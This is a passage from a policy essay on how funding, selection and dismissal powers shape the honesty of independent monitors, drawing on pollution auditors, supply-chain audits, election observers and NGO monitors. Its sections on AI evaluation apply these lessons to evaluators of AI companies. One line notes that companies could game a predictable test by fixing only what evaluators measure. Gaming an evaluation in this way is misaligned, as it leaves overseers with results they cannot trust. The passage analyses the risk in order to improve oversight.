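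The new rules are stricter about some conflicts of interest than about others. An auditor may not be related to the plant's owner, hold a financial interest in the plant or audit its own earlier work. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random. But under another rule, an auditor's tasks include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, and Mongabay India reads the rules as letting companies hire auditors. The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines and do not mention re-checks of auditors' readings, though officials keep their own powers of inspection.

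They also make the auditors more dependent on the state. The central government can bar an auditor permanently for misconduct, give it binding directions, and withdraw the status of the agency that certifies and registers auditors. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's report prevails. This rule may be sensible when a private auditor has been too lenient with a plant, but it offers no protection when officials are too lenient, for instance because the government wants the plant to stay open.

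### Factory audits in global supply chains

Multinational brands also rely on outside auditors, who check whether suppliers follow codes of conduct, such as those on fire exits and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or less in-house training, and when all its members were men.

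Short and colleagues give two reasons why repeated contact might matter. Auditors tend to look where they looked last time, so they miss new problems. They can also become friendly with the managers and start to share their point of view.

Auditors, then, seem to do better with general experience but worse when they are familiar with the factory they audit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) takes this as support for rotating auditors. It adds that auditors with training in auditing reported more violations, while those with higher educational credentials did not. But Gujarat's three-year limit was already a form of rotation, and its auditors misreported anyway. Rotation cannot do much if the audited plant picks the next auditor, because every candidate has a reason to seem lenient.

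This evidence is broader but weaker than the Gujarat experiment. No second team re-checked the factories, so the data show the violations auditors reported but not the ones they missed. Nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit, and a supplier that pays for its own audit might be better run than one whose buyer insists on paying. A returning auditor might find fewer problems because the factory fixed the old ones. Statistical adjustment can reduce these doubts but not remove them. The payment result is more believable because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment.

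### When the state pays

Most of the statistics do not show that state money works in the same way and makes non-profits reluctant to criticise the government, at least on the measures researchers have used.

The best-known test came out of an American argument about public grants to religious charities. Critics of the Bush administration's "faith-based" programmes feared that religious groups would stop criticising policy once they depended on public money (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2004). In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) used a national survey of religious congregations and a panel study that followed non-profits in Minneapolis–St Paul over time. They found either no relationship between government funding and political activity or a positive one.

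Later work mostly agrees. *Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 218 effect sizes from 38 studies, finds a slight positive association between levels of government funding and policy advocacy. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted 19 forms of engagement into partnership with government, contributions that supplement its work, and adversarial pressure on it. Non-profits that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three. The adversarial result matters most here, because a measure that combined all three could count a group as outspoken just for sitting on more committees.

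The American pattern may not hold everywhere. Among organisations in the EU's lobbying register, those that get a larger share of their budget from government spend substantially less on lobbying. Spending is a narrow measure, though, because a group with good contacts in a ministry may not need to spend much.

Grants could plausibly increase advocacy because they pay for staff, who then have time to follow policy, and bring a group into regular contact with officials. They also give the group a programme to defend. Most surveys count a charity as politically active if it lobbies against cuts to its own grant, although it is hardly acting as a watchdog when it does so.

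The harder problem is selection, because governments do not award grants at random. To take invented figures, suppose ten large groups would each publish ten critical reports a year without a grant, and ninety small groups would each publish two. The state funds only the large groups, which have the staff to apply, and each of them then drops two reports for fear of losing the money. In a survey, the funded groups would appear four times as critical as the others, with eight reports each against two, even though the grants had suppressed a fifth of their criticism.

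Selection can also work in the other direction. A ministry may avoid its fiercest critics, and some critics refuse to apply, so funded groups will look less critical even if the money did not change their behaviour. Following the same group before and after a grant, as the Minneapolis–St Paul panel allows, controls for fixed differences such as a group's temperament, but not for changes that coincide with the grant, such as the arrival of a new director who is good at both fundraising and campaigning.

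A meta-analysis inherits these weaknesses from the studies it pools. Pooling thirty-eight studies with the same selection problem makes the average more precise, but it can still be wrong. The statistics are good evidence against the claim that public money generally silences non-profits, but much weaker evidence that a particular watchdog will publish a damaging finding about the agency that funds it.

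The sample adds to the doubt because Chaves and colleagues studied groups whose main purpose was not advocacy, such as congregations and social service agencies. A grant may free up time for a food bank to do political work on the side. A watchdog's main work is criticism, so it has more to lose than a food bank if a funder takes offence or readers stop believing it.

### When the state cuts off other people's money

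A government can also threaten a watchdog's income from other sources. Under a law Ethiopia passed in 2009, organisations that received more than 10% of their income from abroad could not work on human rights or several related subjects. Few Ethiopian groups could raise enough at home to replace foreign grants.

Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash studied the effects of Ethiopia's funding rule in *Who Survived?* (2015). Most local human rights groups disappeared, and the survivors moved to permitted subjects or relabelled their work. Most of the country's "briefcase" organisations, which existed largely on paper to attract grants, also disappeared, so counting lost organisations would exaggerate the loss of real scrutiny. The study had no comparison group, and Ethiopia passed a sweeping anti-terrorism law in the same year as the funding rule, so the rule may not explain all of these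 changes. But the change of subject fits the rule closely, because the rule restricted money by topic and groups left the restricted topics.

The Ethiopian groups that stopped investigating abuses went silent or worked on something else. They did not start publishing favourable reports about the government. A reader who examined only the reports that still came out would find nothing wrong with them.

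### Paying, choosing and dismissing

Whoever pays a watchdog usually has several other powers over it, and some of these seem to matter more than the money. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the proverb that he who pays the piper calls the tune.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can end the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the board by withdrawing a certificate | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
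| Gujarat, experiment | A research fund | A lottery | The board, but not the plant | 5% falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed fee | Software, at random | The board, but not the plant | No published measure of accuracy |
| American non-profits with state grants | The state, among others | The state picks the grantees | The state can end the grant | Advocacy the same or slightly higher |
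| Ethiopian rights groups after 2009 | Foreign donors | The groups and their donors | The Ethiopian state | Most groups closed or changed subject |

The firms that worked under both Gujarat systems at once are the best evidence against the simple version of the proverb. They kept taking money from polluting plants while reporting much more honestly on the plants assigned to them by lot. Income from the industry did not make them lenient in all their reports, but their honesty on each job depended on whether the plant could reward or punish them for the report and whether anyone would check it.

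The old system also shows that the power to dismiss auditors has little effect without information. The board could always strike off a dishonest firm, but it had no independent readings to prove the dishonesty. The plant knew what its auditor had written and could act on it the following year. Re-checks gave the regulator similar knowledge. The reclaimable payment in Bova et al.'s model would also require it.

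Gujarat's current arrangement could answer more of the question than any other in the table. Plants there pay their auditors but do not choose them, so a new round of re-checks would show whether a company's money does harm when the company no longer controls who receives it. If auditors reported about as honestly as in the experiment, regulators could worry less about who funds an audit and more about who selects the auditor. If they reported less honestly, the lack of the experiment's re-checks and bonuses would be as likely an explanation as the source of the fee, unless the board also varied re-checks and bonuses at random.

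The state can refuse to renew a grant, yet the surveys find no general loss of advocacy among non-profits that receive state money. Perhaps most have enough other income to risk losing a grant, or they seldom criticize the office that awards it. Both explanations imply that a group that depends on a single public funder and reports on that funder is in a weaker position than the survey averages suggest.

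### How far this carries to AI

The basic conflict of interest applies to AI auditors too, since there is no obvious reason why they would resist it better than pollution auditors did, but the remedies are harder to transfer.

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could put the same instruments in the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be re-checked in a similar way, with a second team putting a fixed set of questions to the same saved version of a model to see whether the scores match. But companies update their systems often, so a re-check ten days later might measure a different product. On open-ended judgements, such as how much a model would help someone planning an attack, two honest teams could disagree, and a regulator would struggle to tell leniency from a difference of opinion.

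Random assignment requires many qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two or three organisations can test the most advanced models, assigning them at random changes little, since each will soon audit the same few developers again. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may suit fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, such as financial accounting. Advanced AI is probably one of those fields, but longer assignments also make auditors more familiar with their clients, which was associated with fewer reported violations in supply chains.

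The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator had a record of acting. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of them. An authority that seldom penalises AI companies could pay for honest audits and still not change how the companies behave. A former head of the pollution board in the state of Bihar told Mongabay India, speaking of the 2025 rules, that auditors can report violations but the authorities have to act on them.

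The findings about state money apply least well to AI oversight. Surveys of charities measure how much advocacy a group does, but an AI authority needs to know whether an evaluator softened a specific finding. An evaluator on a government grant could campaign for stricter AI laws and still go easy on a chatbot bought by the department that funds the grant. The surveys would record that evaluator as highly active. To detect the leniency, a second team with no stake in the grant would have to test the same chatbot, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat sent second teams to repeat the original checks.

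## Studies of election monitors: bias, imitation and public trust

Several groups of election monitors often watch the same vote and publish their verdicts within days, so researchers can compare the reports and ask why one group praised an election that another condemned. Researchers can seldom compare auditors this way, because usually only one auditor examines a given plant or AI system.

### Who invites the monitors and who pays them

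Citizen observers usually belong to domestic civil society groups. The ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online reference work on elections, describes international observers as accredited foreigners who come at the government's invitation. Some work for intergovernmental organisations such as the European Union, the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose member states pay for the missions. Others work for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, which depend on donors, often including governments.

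A mission typically sends a small team to follow the campaign and a larger one to visit polling stations and watch the count. Some missions also record the results at a sample of stations and check the official total against them. The political scientist Judith Kelley calculated in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012) that the average mission had 80 observers on election day, spent 24 days in the country and wrote a 39-page final report.

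Under the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, the monitors' shared code, missions should not take money from the government whose election they observe. They still need that government's invitation, however. Before Zimbabwe's election in 2000, Robert Mugabe's government tried to select observers it thought would be favourable. It limited the size of missions, refused some groups accreditation and kept observers away from important work before polling day. According to the ACE Project, some groups adapted their delegations to these limits, while others denounced them.

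In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), Susan Hyde argues that leaders who plan to cheat may still invite observers because governments with a democratic reputation receive foreign benefits, such as aid. By 2012, monitors attended 80–85% of elections outside the established democracies, so a refusal to invite them would stand out.

Donor governments consider election observers' verdicts when they decide on aid, and some lenders use them too. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, whose founding agreement commits it to countries that practise multiparty democracy, cites observers' findings in its country strategies.

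Monitors' verdicts also affect domestic politics. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that a reputable report of fraud helps citizens organise against the government, while a reputable clean report discredits losers who allege fraud without cause. In Ukraine in 2004, observers' criticism strengthened the street protests and helped bring about the complaint that led the Supreme Court to annul the vote.

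### How often monitors approve a bad election

Kelley's project covers 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had monitors. Her team coded more than 40,000 pages from over 600 missions, as well as the US State Department's human rights reports, which also cover elections without monitors.

The coding rules, in Kelley's *Dataset on International Election Monitoring (DIEM)* (2010), separate a group's headline from its detailed findings. Two trained students coded every document and then reconciled their differences. They began with the overall verdict, using only the summary, introduction, conclusion and press statements:

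- An election counted as acceptable if the group held that it reflected the will of the people, even if the group added that serious irregularities had marred it.
- It counted as unacceptable if the group called it fraudulent, judged that it fell short of international standards or seriously questioned the outcome.
- It counted as ambiguous if the group gave no clear opinion or declined to give one.

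The students then read the whole report and rated specific problems, such as cheating before polling day or violence on the day itself, from 0 (none) to 3 (major). The data would therefore show if a group approved the election on page 1 but described widespread ballot-stuffing on page 20.

Kelley's *D-Minus Elections* (2009) analysed 591 monitoring missions and found that the quality of an election did not fully explain whether monitors endorsed it. Endorsements were also associated with the interests of the monitors' member states or donors, fear of violence and the wish to promote democracy, even after Kelley accounted as well as she could for the type and level of irregularities.

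Her later book, *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), describes five such influences, which the ACE Project summarises. Intergovernmental organisations with less democratic members are the least likely to criticise other undemocratic states, perhaps because their members want to avoid questions about their own elections. Donor governments' policies can affect verdicts, especially where aid is at stake. Monitors may praise a flawed election that improves on the last one to encourage further progress, and they may soften a verdict that could set off violence. They are also much more likely to condemn open fraud around polling day than administrative problems or abuses months earlier. This pattern is hard to interpret because some groups may deliberately give election-day fraud more weight.

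Smaller NGOs criticised elections more freely than large regional intergovernmental organisations did. The large organisations usually have better equipment, better contacts and more leverage over the host government, but they also have more political interests to protect. As one remedy, Kelley considers having them observe less and give NGOs grants to do it instead. But she warns that NGOs that depend heavily on those grants could be captured too.

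The politics of a regional organisation can affect which leaders its election observers condemn. *Not Free or Credible*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that regional observers did not condemn the incumbents in Chad and Benin because African regional bodies put the stability of political elites first. These bodies tend to condemn only leaders who cause trouble for neighbouring states or rig their own elections incompetently. The Gambia's Yahya Jammeh had done both by 2017, when West African leaders used his bungled rigging as grounds to push him out.

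A monitor can also have a stake in an election it helped to run. The OSCE supervised Bosnia and Herzegovina's 1996 election, and Kelley uses the case to show how a large investment creates pressure to report success. The same problem could affect a government institute that helps a company build a safety system and later evaluates it.

Western observers can be biased too. Dodsworth (2018), in *Double standards*, examined 633 elections attended by Western observers between 1991 and 2012. The observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than at elections of the same quality elsewhere. Until 2001, their habit of rewarding progress explained part of the gap. After that, the risk of violence made them less likely to allege fraud, and there was weaker evidence that military alliances did too, but neither explained the regional difference.

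Dodsworth found that observers in the later period alleged fraud more often in countries that received more foreign aid. Dodsworth had expected aid to make observers more lenient, since critics say aid officials have pressed them to tone down their reports. Those accounts may still be true of some missions, but they do not describe the average one.

Neither Kelley nor Dodsworth had a check as reliable as the repeat readings in Gujarat, because nobody can rerun an election to measure the fraud in it. Kelley compared monitors with each other and with the State Department, which has its own allies to protect. Dodsworth used ratings by country experts, some of whom had probably read the observers' reports.

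Kelley found many cases in which monitors were too lenient but none in which they invented fraud, so she usually treats the most critical report as the most credible. One favourable verdict among several critical ones is therefore weak evidence in a government's favour.

### What good monitors change

Kelley classed an organisation as high-quality if it criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time. She calls the cut-off arbitrary but clear. Eight organisations met it, including the Carter Center, the OSCE and the Organization of American States. The table shows how elections turned out with and without these monitors. It leaves out single-party states, countries already rated free and a few special cases, such as elections after a coup.

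| Monitors present | Elections with a change of power | Elections of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 35% | 61% |
| Low-quality only | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

Low-quality monitors made almost no difference. The better results with high-quality monitors may partly reflect which leaders invite them, because a leader who is prepared to lose has less reason to keep strict observers out. Stronger evidence of an effect comes from Hyde's comparison of polling stations in Armenia's 2003 election, where the incumbent received fewer votes at the stations that observers visited.

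The improvement did not last. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* recounts that after the OSCE condemned the 2003 vote, Armenia's leaders turned to biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. The monitors gave the 2007 election a passing grade. The same article describes a study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007, in which high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law. One plausible reason is that governments under observation stop stuffing ballot boxes and start controlling courts and broadcasters, which does more lasting damage. AI companies could similarly respond to a predictable test by fixing only what the evaluator measures.

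### Monitors invited to give praise

Ten observer groups attended Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, wrote ten pages and called the election competitive, open and free. GUAM, a smaller regional organisation, declared that the vote had met the OSCE's standards.

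Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) use this example in *Zombies Ahead* to introduce low-quality monitors, which many researchers call "zombies". They define zombies as groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They identified 141 monitoring organisations at 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed roughly level. By the end of the period, the two kinds attended about the same number of elections.

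Low-quality missions may consist of a few people who arrive for polling day and visit few or no polling stations. Some praise the election before voting has ended. These missions often have official-sounding names and bring former politicians, so the public has trouble telling them from professional missions.

Debre and Morgenbesser's *Out of the Shadows* (2017) describes the governments' strategy as mock compliance. Turning all observers away would hurt a government, and so would admitting only honest ones. A government can avoid both harms by changing who judges the election and which standard they apply. The article's cases are Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt. Other researchers had ranked the Cambodian and Zimbabwean elections fifth and sixth worst of the 73 held in 2013.

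Cambodia had banned its main opposition party before the 2018 election, and Western states declined to send observers. Shekhovtsov (2018), in *The Globalisation of Pro-Kremlin Networks of Politically Biased Election Observation*, found that the authorities again wanted friendly Western voices to approve the vote. By staying away, the Western missions avoided appearing to endorse a sham election, but they also left the observing to politically biased observers.

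Daxecker and Schneider argue in *Who Invites Whom?* that incumbents invite a mixture of strict and lenient monitors because disagreement raises their chance of getting at least one favorable verdict. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) found in *Competing Verdicts* that conflicting verdicts leave people less certain whether misconduct took place and whether the observers are reliable. Protests are also less likely than when the observers agree in their criticism. A lenient monitor can therefore be useful to a government even if hardly anyone believes its verdict.

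Low-quality "zombie" monitors do not seem to serve only dictators. Bush and colleagues found only patchy evidence that they appear mostly in dictatorships. Democratic Botswana often hosts them, and some authoritarian states host none. Ties to Russia were a more reliable predictor. A country that was average in other respects had a 42% chance of hosting a low-quality monitor if it sent no exports to Russia, and a 60% chance if it sent a quarter of its exports there. These are correlations, but Russia's role in supplying such monitors is well documented. After observers' criticism helped set off uprisings in neighbouring countries, Russia encouraged friendlier groups, including a nominally independent NGO whose reports were almost identical to those of the CIS.

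### The Declaration and its signatories

The United Nations, the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute initiated the 2005 Declaration. Its endorsers, of which Bush and colleagues count 54, accept that monitors should examine the whole electoral process and publish their findings. The founders hoped that endorsing the Declaration would give host countries and the public a reason to trust an observer group.

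The ACE Project notes that groups can endorse the Declaration without vetting or a trial period, and that no mechanism exists to assess their later work. Endorsers can hold one another to account to a limited extent, but fewer than half attend the annual meetings on putting it into practice.

We can use Bush and colleagues' data to test how well endorsing the Declaration indicates a monitor's quality. The researchers classified each monitor by whether it had endorsed the Declaration and by whether more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. The second criterion is lenient, since high-quality monitors' reports average 43 pages. The table combines the researchers' totals.

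| | Passed the report test | Failed it | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Declaration (34 groups) | 20 | 14 | 41% |
| Did not endorse it (107 groups) | 8 | 99 | 93% |

A missing signature is thus a good warning sign, but a signature offers little reassurance, because signing is easy and any group that wants to look professional has every reason to do it. The test also gives the wrong result for some groups. The World Peace Council, which seldom observes elections, may have failed to sign only because it did not know about the Declaration.

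Many monitors fail the report test because they do not control their own reports. The Southern African Development Community, which has not signed, trains its observers and has a code of conduct, but its member states do not let it release final reports. The Economic Community of West African States says it writes detailed reports, but its members usually keep them private too. In the ACE Project's *"Zombie" election monitors*, a 2017 discussion among practitioners, one participant complained that even well-known observers often give their reports to the government, which then suppresses the critical ones.

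Kelley suggests that honest monitoring groups include a statement of conflicts of interest in each report and describe any attempt to interfere with the mission. She also wants monitors to refuse invitations that leave them too little time or access. The Organization of American States declined Venezuela's invitation in 2004 after getting two weeks' notice, and the OSCE stayed away from Russia in 2008. She acknowledges that when monitors refuse, observers friendlier to the government will probably take their place.

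### Which monitors voters believe

Rulers can usually find out which monitors are lenient, but voters have much less information. Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather have used survey experiments to study how voters decide whom to trust.

Researchers ran an experiment in Tunisia just after the October 2014 parliamentary election, randomly varying which observers people heard about. Hearing about observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are authoritarian states, raised confidence in the election more than hearing about observers from the EU or the United States. The Western missions had better methods, but Tunisians saw the Arab League's observers as relatively capable and unbiased. Voters seem to have judged monitors partly by where they came from, whereas a specialist would have looked at how often each group had criticised bad elections.

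*Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), which draws on surveys from Georgia and the United States, finds that whether foreigners strengthen or weaken trust in an election depends on who they are, on the country and on which party a voter supports. A monitor's report therefore does not reach a neutral audience. Supporters of the losing side, for instance, may already be convinced of fraud.

Domestic observers do not automatically earn public trust either. Research in Tunisia and Zambia found that citizens thought them less capable and less neutral than some international groups. Combining different kinds of observers may build more trust. *Voters more trusting of elections when polls are supervised by multiple groups* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which voters were more likely to believe a count when officials, party representatives and non-partisan observers had all supervised it. These supervisors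 have opposing interests and watch the same count, so each can catch the others cheating, a safeguard voters lack when separate missions issue competing verdicts.

Some watchdogs try to earn trust by publishing their methods. This lets experts check the work, but the Tunisian result suggests that many other people will judge a watchdog by its name and nationality.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

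In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, and it later cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, its development agency. The National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, which relied mainly on American public money, had to lay off staff and close programmes. Both were among Kelley's eight high-quality organisations. They had also trained and supported citizen observer groups abroad, so the cuts affected those groups too.

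According to Bush and colleagues, the two institutes observed 76 and 60 national elections between 2000 and 2020, compared with 243 for the OSCE's election office and 214 for the EU. Most high-quality observation could therefore continue, but intergovernmental organisations, whose member states have interests to protect, now do a larger share of it. Bush and colleagues' data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether low-quality monitors have replaced the institutes.

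These institutes lost their money because the government that paid them had changed its priorities, not because of a verdict on any particular election. A rule against taking money from the host country does not protect a group from this, however strictly the group follows it.

A shortage of money can also compromise the groups that survive it. The ACE Project noted that as some donors lost interest in observation, monitors began to combine it with advising governments. A group that has advised an election authority on what equipment to buy can no longer assess that authority neutrally.

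### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI companies, like governments that host election monitors, usually decide who may inspect them. A company can admit an evaluator late, limit what the evaluator sees or pick one known to be lenient. An evaluator that refuses poor terms protects its reputation but may lose the work to a less demanding rival. A company could also invite both strict and lenient evaluators and quote the report it prefers. If the public responds as it does to conflicting verdicts on elections, the strict report will lose some of its influence.

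AI evaluators also have a shared code, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The Declaration's record suggests that unless someone checks the signatories' work, such a code will mainly expose the evaluators who refuse to sign.

Other features of election monitoring have no close counterpart in AI. An election takes place on an announced date in thousands of public places, where voters, journalists and party agents can see part of it. People would know a vote had taken place even if every monitor stayed silent, whereas an AI company can run a test internally without anyone outside hearing of it.

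Elections also attract many observers at once, so Kelley could identify the lenient ones and readers can give the most critical report the most weight. Neither is possible when a company admits only one evaluator.

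## Case histories of NGOs appointed as official monitors

Unlike election monitors, who leave soon after the vote, some NGOs have monitored a government or an industry for years with official recognition, long enough for serious disputes over money, access and publication to develop. Three well-documented cases had different outcomes. Cambodia's government dismissed the NGO that monitored its forests, two NGOs withdrew from the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds, and the Landmine Monitor still publishes every year.

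### Global Witness in Cambodia's forests

Timber helped finance Cambodia's armed factions, and in the 1990s most of the proceeds bypassed the treasury. Consultants working for the World Bank estimated in 1998 that 94% of the harvest was illegal. They took much of their information from Global Witness, the London-based group that later tested Facebook's job advertisements. Global Witness had published eleven reports on Cambodia by 1999, and its targets included people close to the prime minister, Hun Sen.

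The main independent account of what followed comes from ODI, a British development think tank. Foreign donors wanted an outsider to check how the government dealt with forest crime, and the World Bank had made an independent monitor a condition of a $30 million loan. Private firms showed little interest because the fee looked too small for the risk to their reputations, so the donors offered the government one candidate, Global Witness, which it accepted in December 1999.

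Global Witness had to check whether the forestry department and the environment ministry recorded crimes properly and took the action they reported. It had the right to read their files and visit forests unaccompanied. But the terms of reference listed 17 duties, including checks on ports and border crossings. ODI doubts that one small group could have done all this, and thinks the list may have led officials to believe that Global Witness could investigate whatever it liked. In its press release, Global Witness welcomed "a direct formal feed into the enforcement process". It also said it would do more of what it already did, which is unlikely to have reassured the officials.

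Foreign governments paid for Global Witness's monitoring. Britain and Australia provided $140,000 for the first year through United Nations bodies. After delays with this money, Global Witness arranged direct funding from Denmark, worth $471,000 for the period up to August 2003. It did so without the agreement of the other donors in Cambodia and lost some of their support.

The original contract set out no procedure for publishing. In January 2001 Global Witness released a report on large-scale illegal logging, timed for a meeting between the government and its donors. The forestry department objected to the timing, and in June the two sides agreed on a protocol:

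1. Global Witness sends a crime report to the agencies, which have five working days to reply.
2. Within 30 days the government explains what it has found and what it plans to do. It then sends an update every 30 days.
3. Global Witness may then publish, after consulting the authority concerned.
4. It may publish sooner if the agencies break the protocol or their investigation is seriously flawed.

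Nobody had the job of settling disputes over the fourth point, so Global Witness had to judge for itself.

The first serious conflict was over Everbright, a Chinese state-owned company. Satellite images and inspections in 2001 pointed to illegal logging inside its concession and in a neighbouring one. Its main subcontractor had family connections to senior officials in the forestry department. Everbright obtained an injunction that kept inspectors out of its plywood factory, and by the time the department got it lifted five days later, no evidence remained. Global Witness published its findings without seeking the department's approval.

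Officials had grievances about Global Witness too. It kept its monitoring and campaigning teams separate, but the campaigners published three major reports on the forest sector during the contract, and critics accused them of using information the monitors had gathered through their official access. The second manager of the monitoring contract also had strong family ties to the political opposition.

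In December 2002 Global Witness reported that police had used violence against villagers protesting outside the forestry department. The government denied this and filed a criminal complaint against the group's coordinator, but withdrew it under pressure from donors. In April 2003 it ended Global Witness's role as monitor. In AFP's *Cambodian government says environment group "broke promises"* (2003), a government spokesman said that the contract was due to expire anyway, and that Global Witness had broken a promise to discuss the accuracy of its reports with officials before releasing them. This accusation is weak for anything published before June 2001, because the contract did not specifically require approval during that period. The US State Department protested, but ODI found little will among the donors to have Global Witness reinstated.

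### A commercial firm takes over

The World Bank's loan still required a monitor, and in December 2003 the role went to SGS, a Swiss inspection company with no history of campaigning on forests. *See No Evil*, a Global Witness article in the Phnom Penh Post, reports that SGS was the only one of ten invited organisations to submit a complete bid. The forestry agency that SGS was supposed to check also hired it, for $425,000 a year from another World Bank loan.

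The new terms were narrower. SGS was not supposed to look for unreported crimes, and forestry officials had to "facilitate" its inspections. The government had 30 working days to verify each quarterly report, after which SGS could publish it even without verification. The World Bank's Inspection Panel still worried that the review might harm SGS's independence.

SGS examined five cases in its first report. In one of them, according to Global Witness, inspectors spent about five minutes at a site a month after the reported logging, saw nobody cutting trees and concluded that the foresters had suppressed the crime. Global Witness was not a neutral source, since SGS had replaced it as monitor, but ODI also found that SGS did little except check the government's case-tracking system. Several of the main donors contacted for the Cambodia Daily's *New Forest Watchdog Releases First Report* either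 had not read the 19-page report or declined to comment.

SGS replied that its brief was to monitor the situation, not to find illegal logging. That was a fair reading of what the donors had wanted in 2003, although some of them were complaining about it by 2005. Monitoring reportedly made up only 7–8% of SGS's work in Cambodia, which was mostly on customs controls, so a harsh report on the foresters could have put much larger contracts at risk.

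ODI warns against treating this as proof that NGOs make better monitors than companies. Global Witness had donors who would put pressure on the government, but most of them had lost interest by the time SGS arrived. In the Phnom Penh Post's *Conflict over forests getting worse, says USAID*, SGS said donors withheld their money because Global Witness had criticised the new monitor. Global Witness answered that the government had driven the donors away by breaking its agreement with them. SGS stopped work around the beginning of 2006, when the money ran out. About a year later, the Phnom Penh Post's *Who's watching the forests?* reported that progress had stalled and that donors and NGOs were reluctant to take on such a politically exposed role.

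### Two departures from the Kimberley Process

In the Kimberley Process, governments certify that shipments of rough diamonds have not financed rebel armies. The scheme started in 2003, and more than 75 countries had joined by 2011. Global Witness exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998 and helped design the scheme. By its own account, it was an official observer from the start (Global Witness, 2011). Partnership Africa Canada, later renamed IMPACT, was also a founding member. Observers could raise violations and propose reforms, but governments decided by consensus, so any one of them could block a change.

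The NGOs raised their own money and published their own reports. The governments and the diamond companies could not punish them by cancelling a contract, but could ignore them.

The dispute that led to the first departure was mainly about Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields, where soldiers had killed and beaten miners. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covered only stones that financed rebels. Governments that wanted Zimbabwe to keep exporting could therefore argue, with some support from the wording, that abuses by a state's own army fell outside the rules. In June 2011 the NGO coalition walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa to protest what Global Witness (2011) called the scheme's failure to address human rights abuses.

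Global Witness left the Kimberley Process in December 2011. In *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (Mail & Guardian, 2011), Global Witness's founding director, Charmian Gooch, said the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of rule-breaking by Venezuela, and violence in Zimbabwe. She also said most consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from.

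Responding for the industry, World Diamond Council president Eli Izhakoff conceded in Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) that the system needed constant review, but said that an organisation could not contribute to improving it after leaving. Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* judged Global Witness's criticism "99% accurate" but disagreed with its conclusion, arguing that the scheme was ineffective rather than outdated and that governments could make it work.

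IMPACT kept seeking change from inside the Kimberley Process for six more years. The scheme considers reforms every five years, and IMPACT left in December 2017 when that year's round ended without the changes it wanted. Its director told the final meeting that "consumers are being sold something that is not real," according to IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017). The World Diamond Council said it was sad to see IMPACT go. Rapaport's *Non-Profit Quits Kimberley Process* reported that the council itself was by then calling for a wider definition of conflict diamonds.

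The groups that stayed did not think the scheme worked well either. The Belgian research group IPIS, which attended the same meeting as a member of the NGO coalition, also wanted a wider definition and stronger checks on governments, and it kept pressing for both from inside. *Kimberley Process Not Effective for Responsible Diamond Governance* (Kabba, 2017) credits the coalition with letting its members raise violations together. That may matter more to small groups in diamond-producing countries than it did to Global Witness, which could get international press coverage without a seat.

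The two sides disagreed mostly about tactics. Global Witness promised to keep working with the coalition, and IMPACT offered to cooperate with any members that wanted reform.

### The Landmine Monitor

The Landmine Monitor has lasted much longer, perhaps partly because no government appointed it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), an NGO network that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, set it up in 1998 to track whether states kept to the new Mine Ban Treaty. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls it the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but says it is not a formal inspectorate. More than a dozen researchers cover over 30 countries, working mostly from public information. Their findings supplement the reports that member states must file about themselves.

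Most of the named funders are governments. Those listed as of 1 November 2025 were Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, the Holy See and private donors. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether the Monitor could survive the loss of its largest funder.

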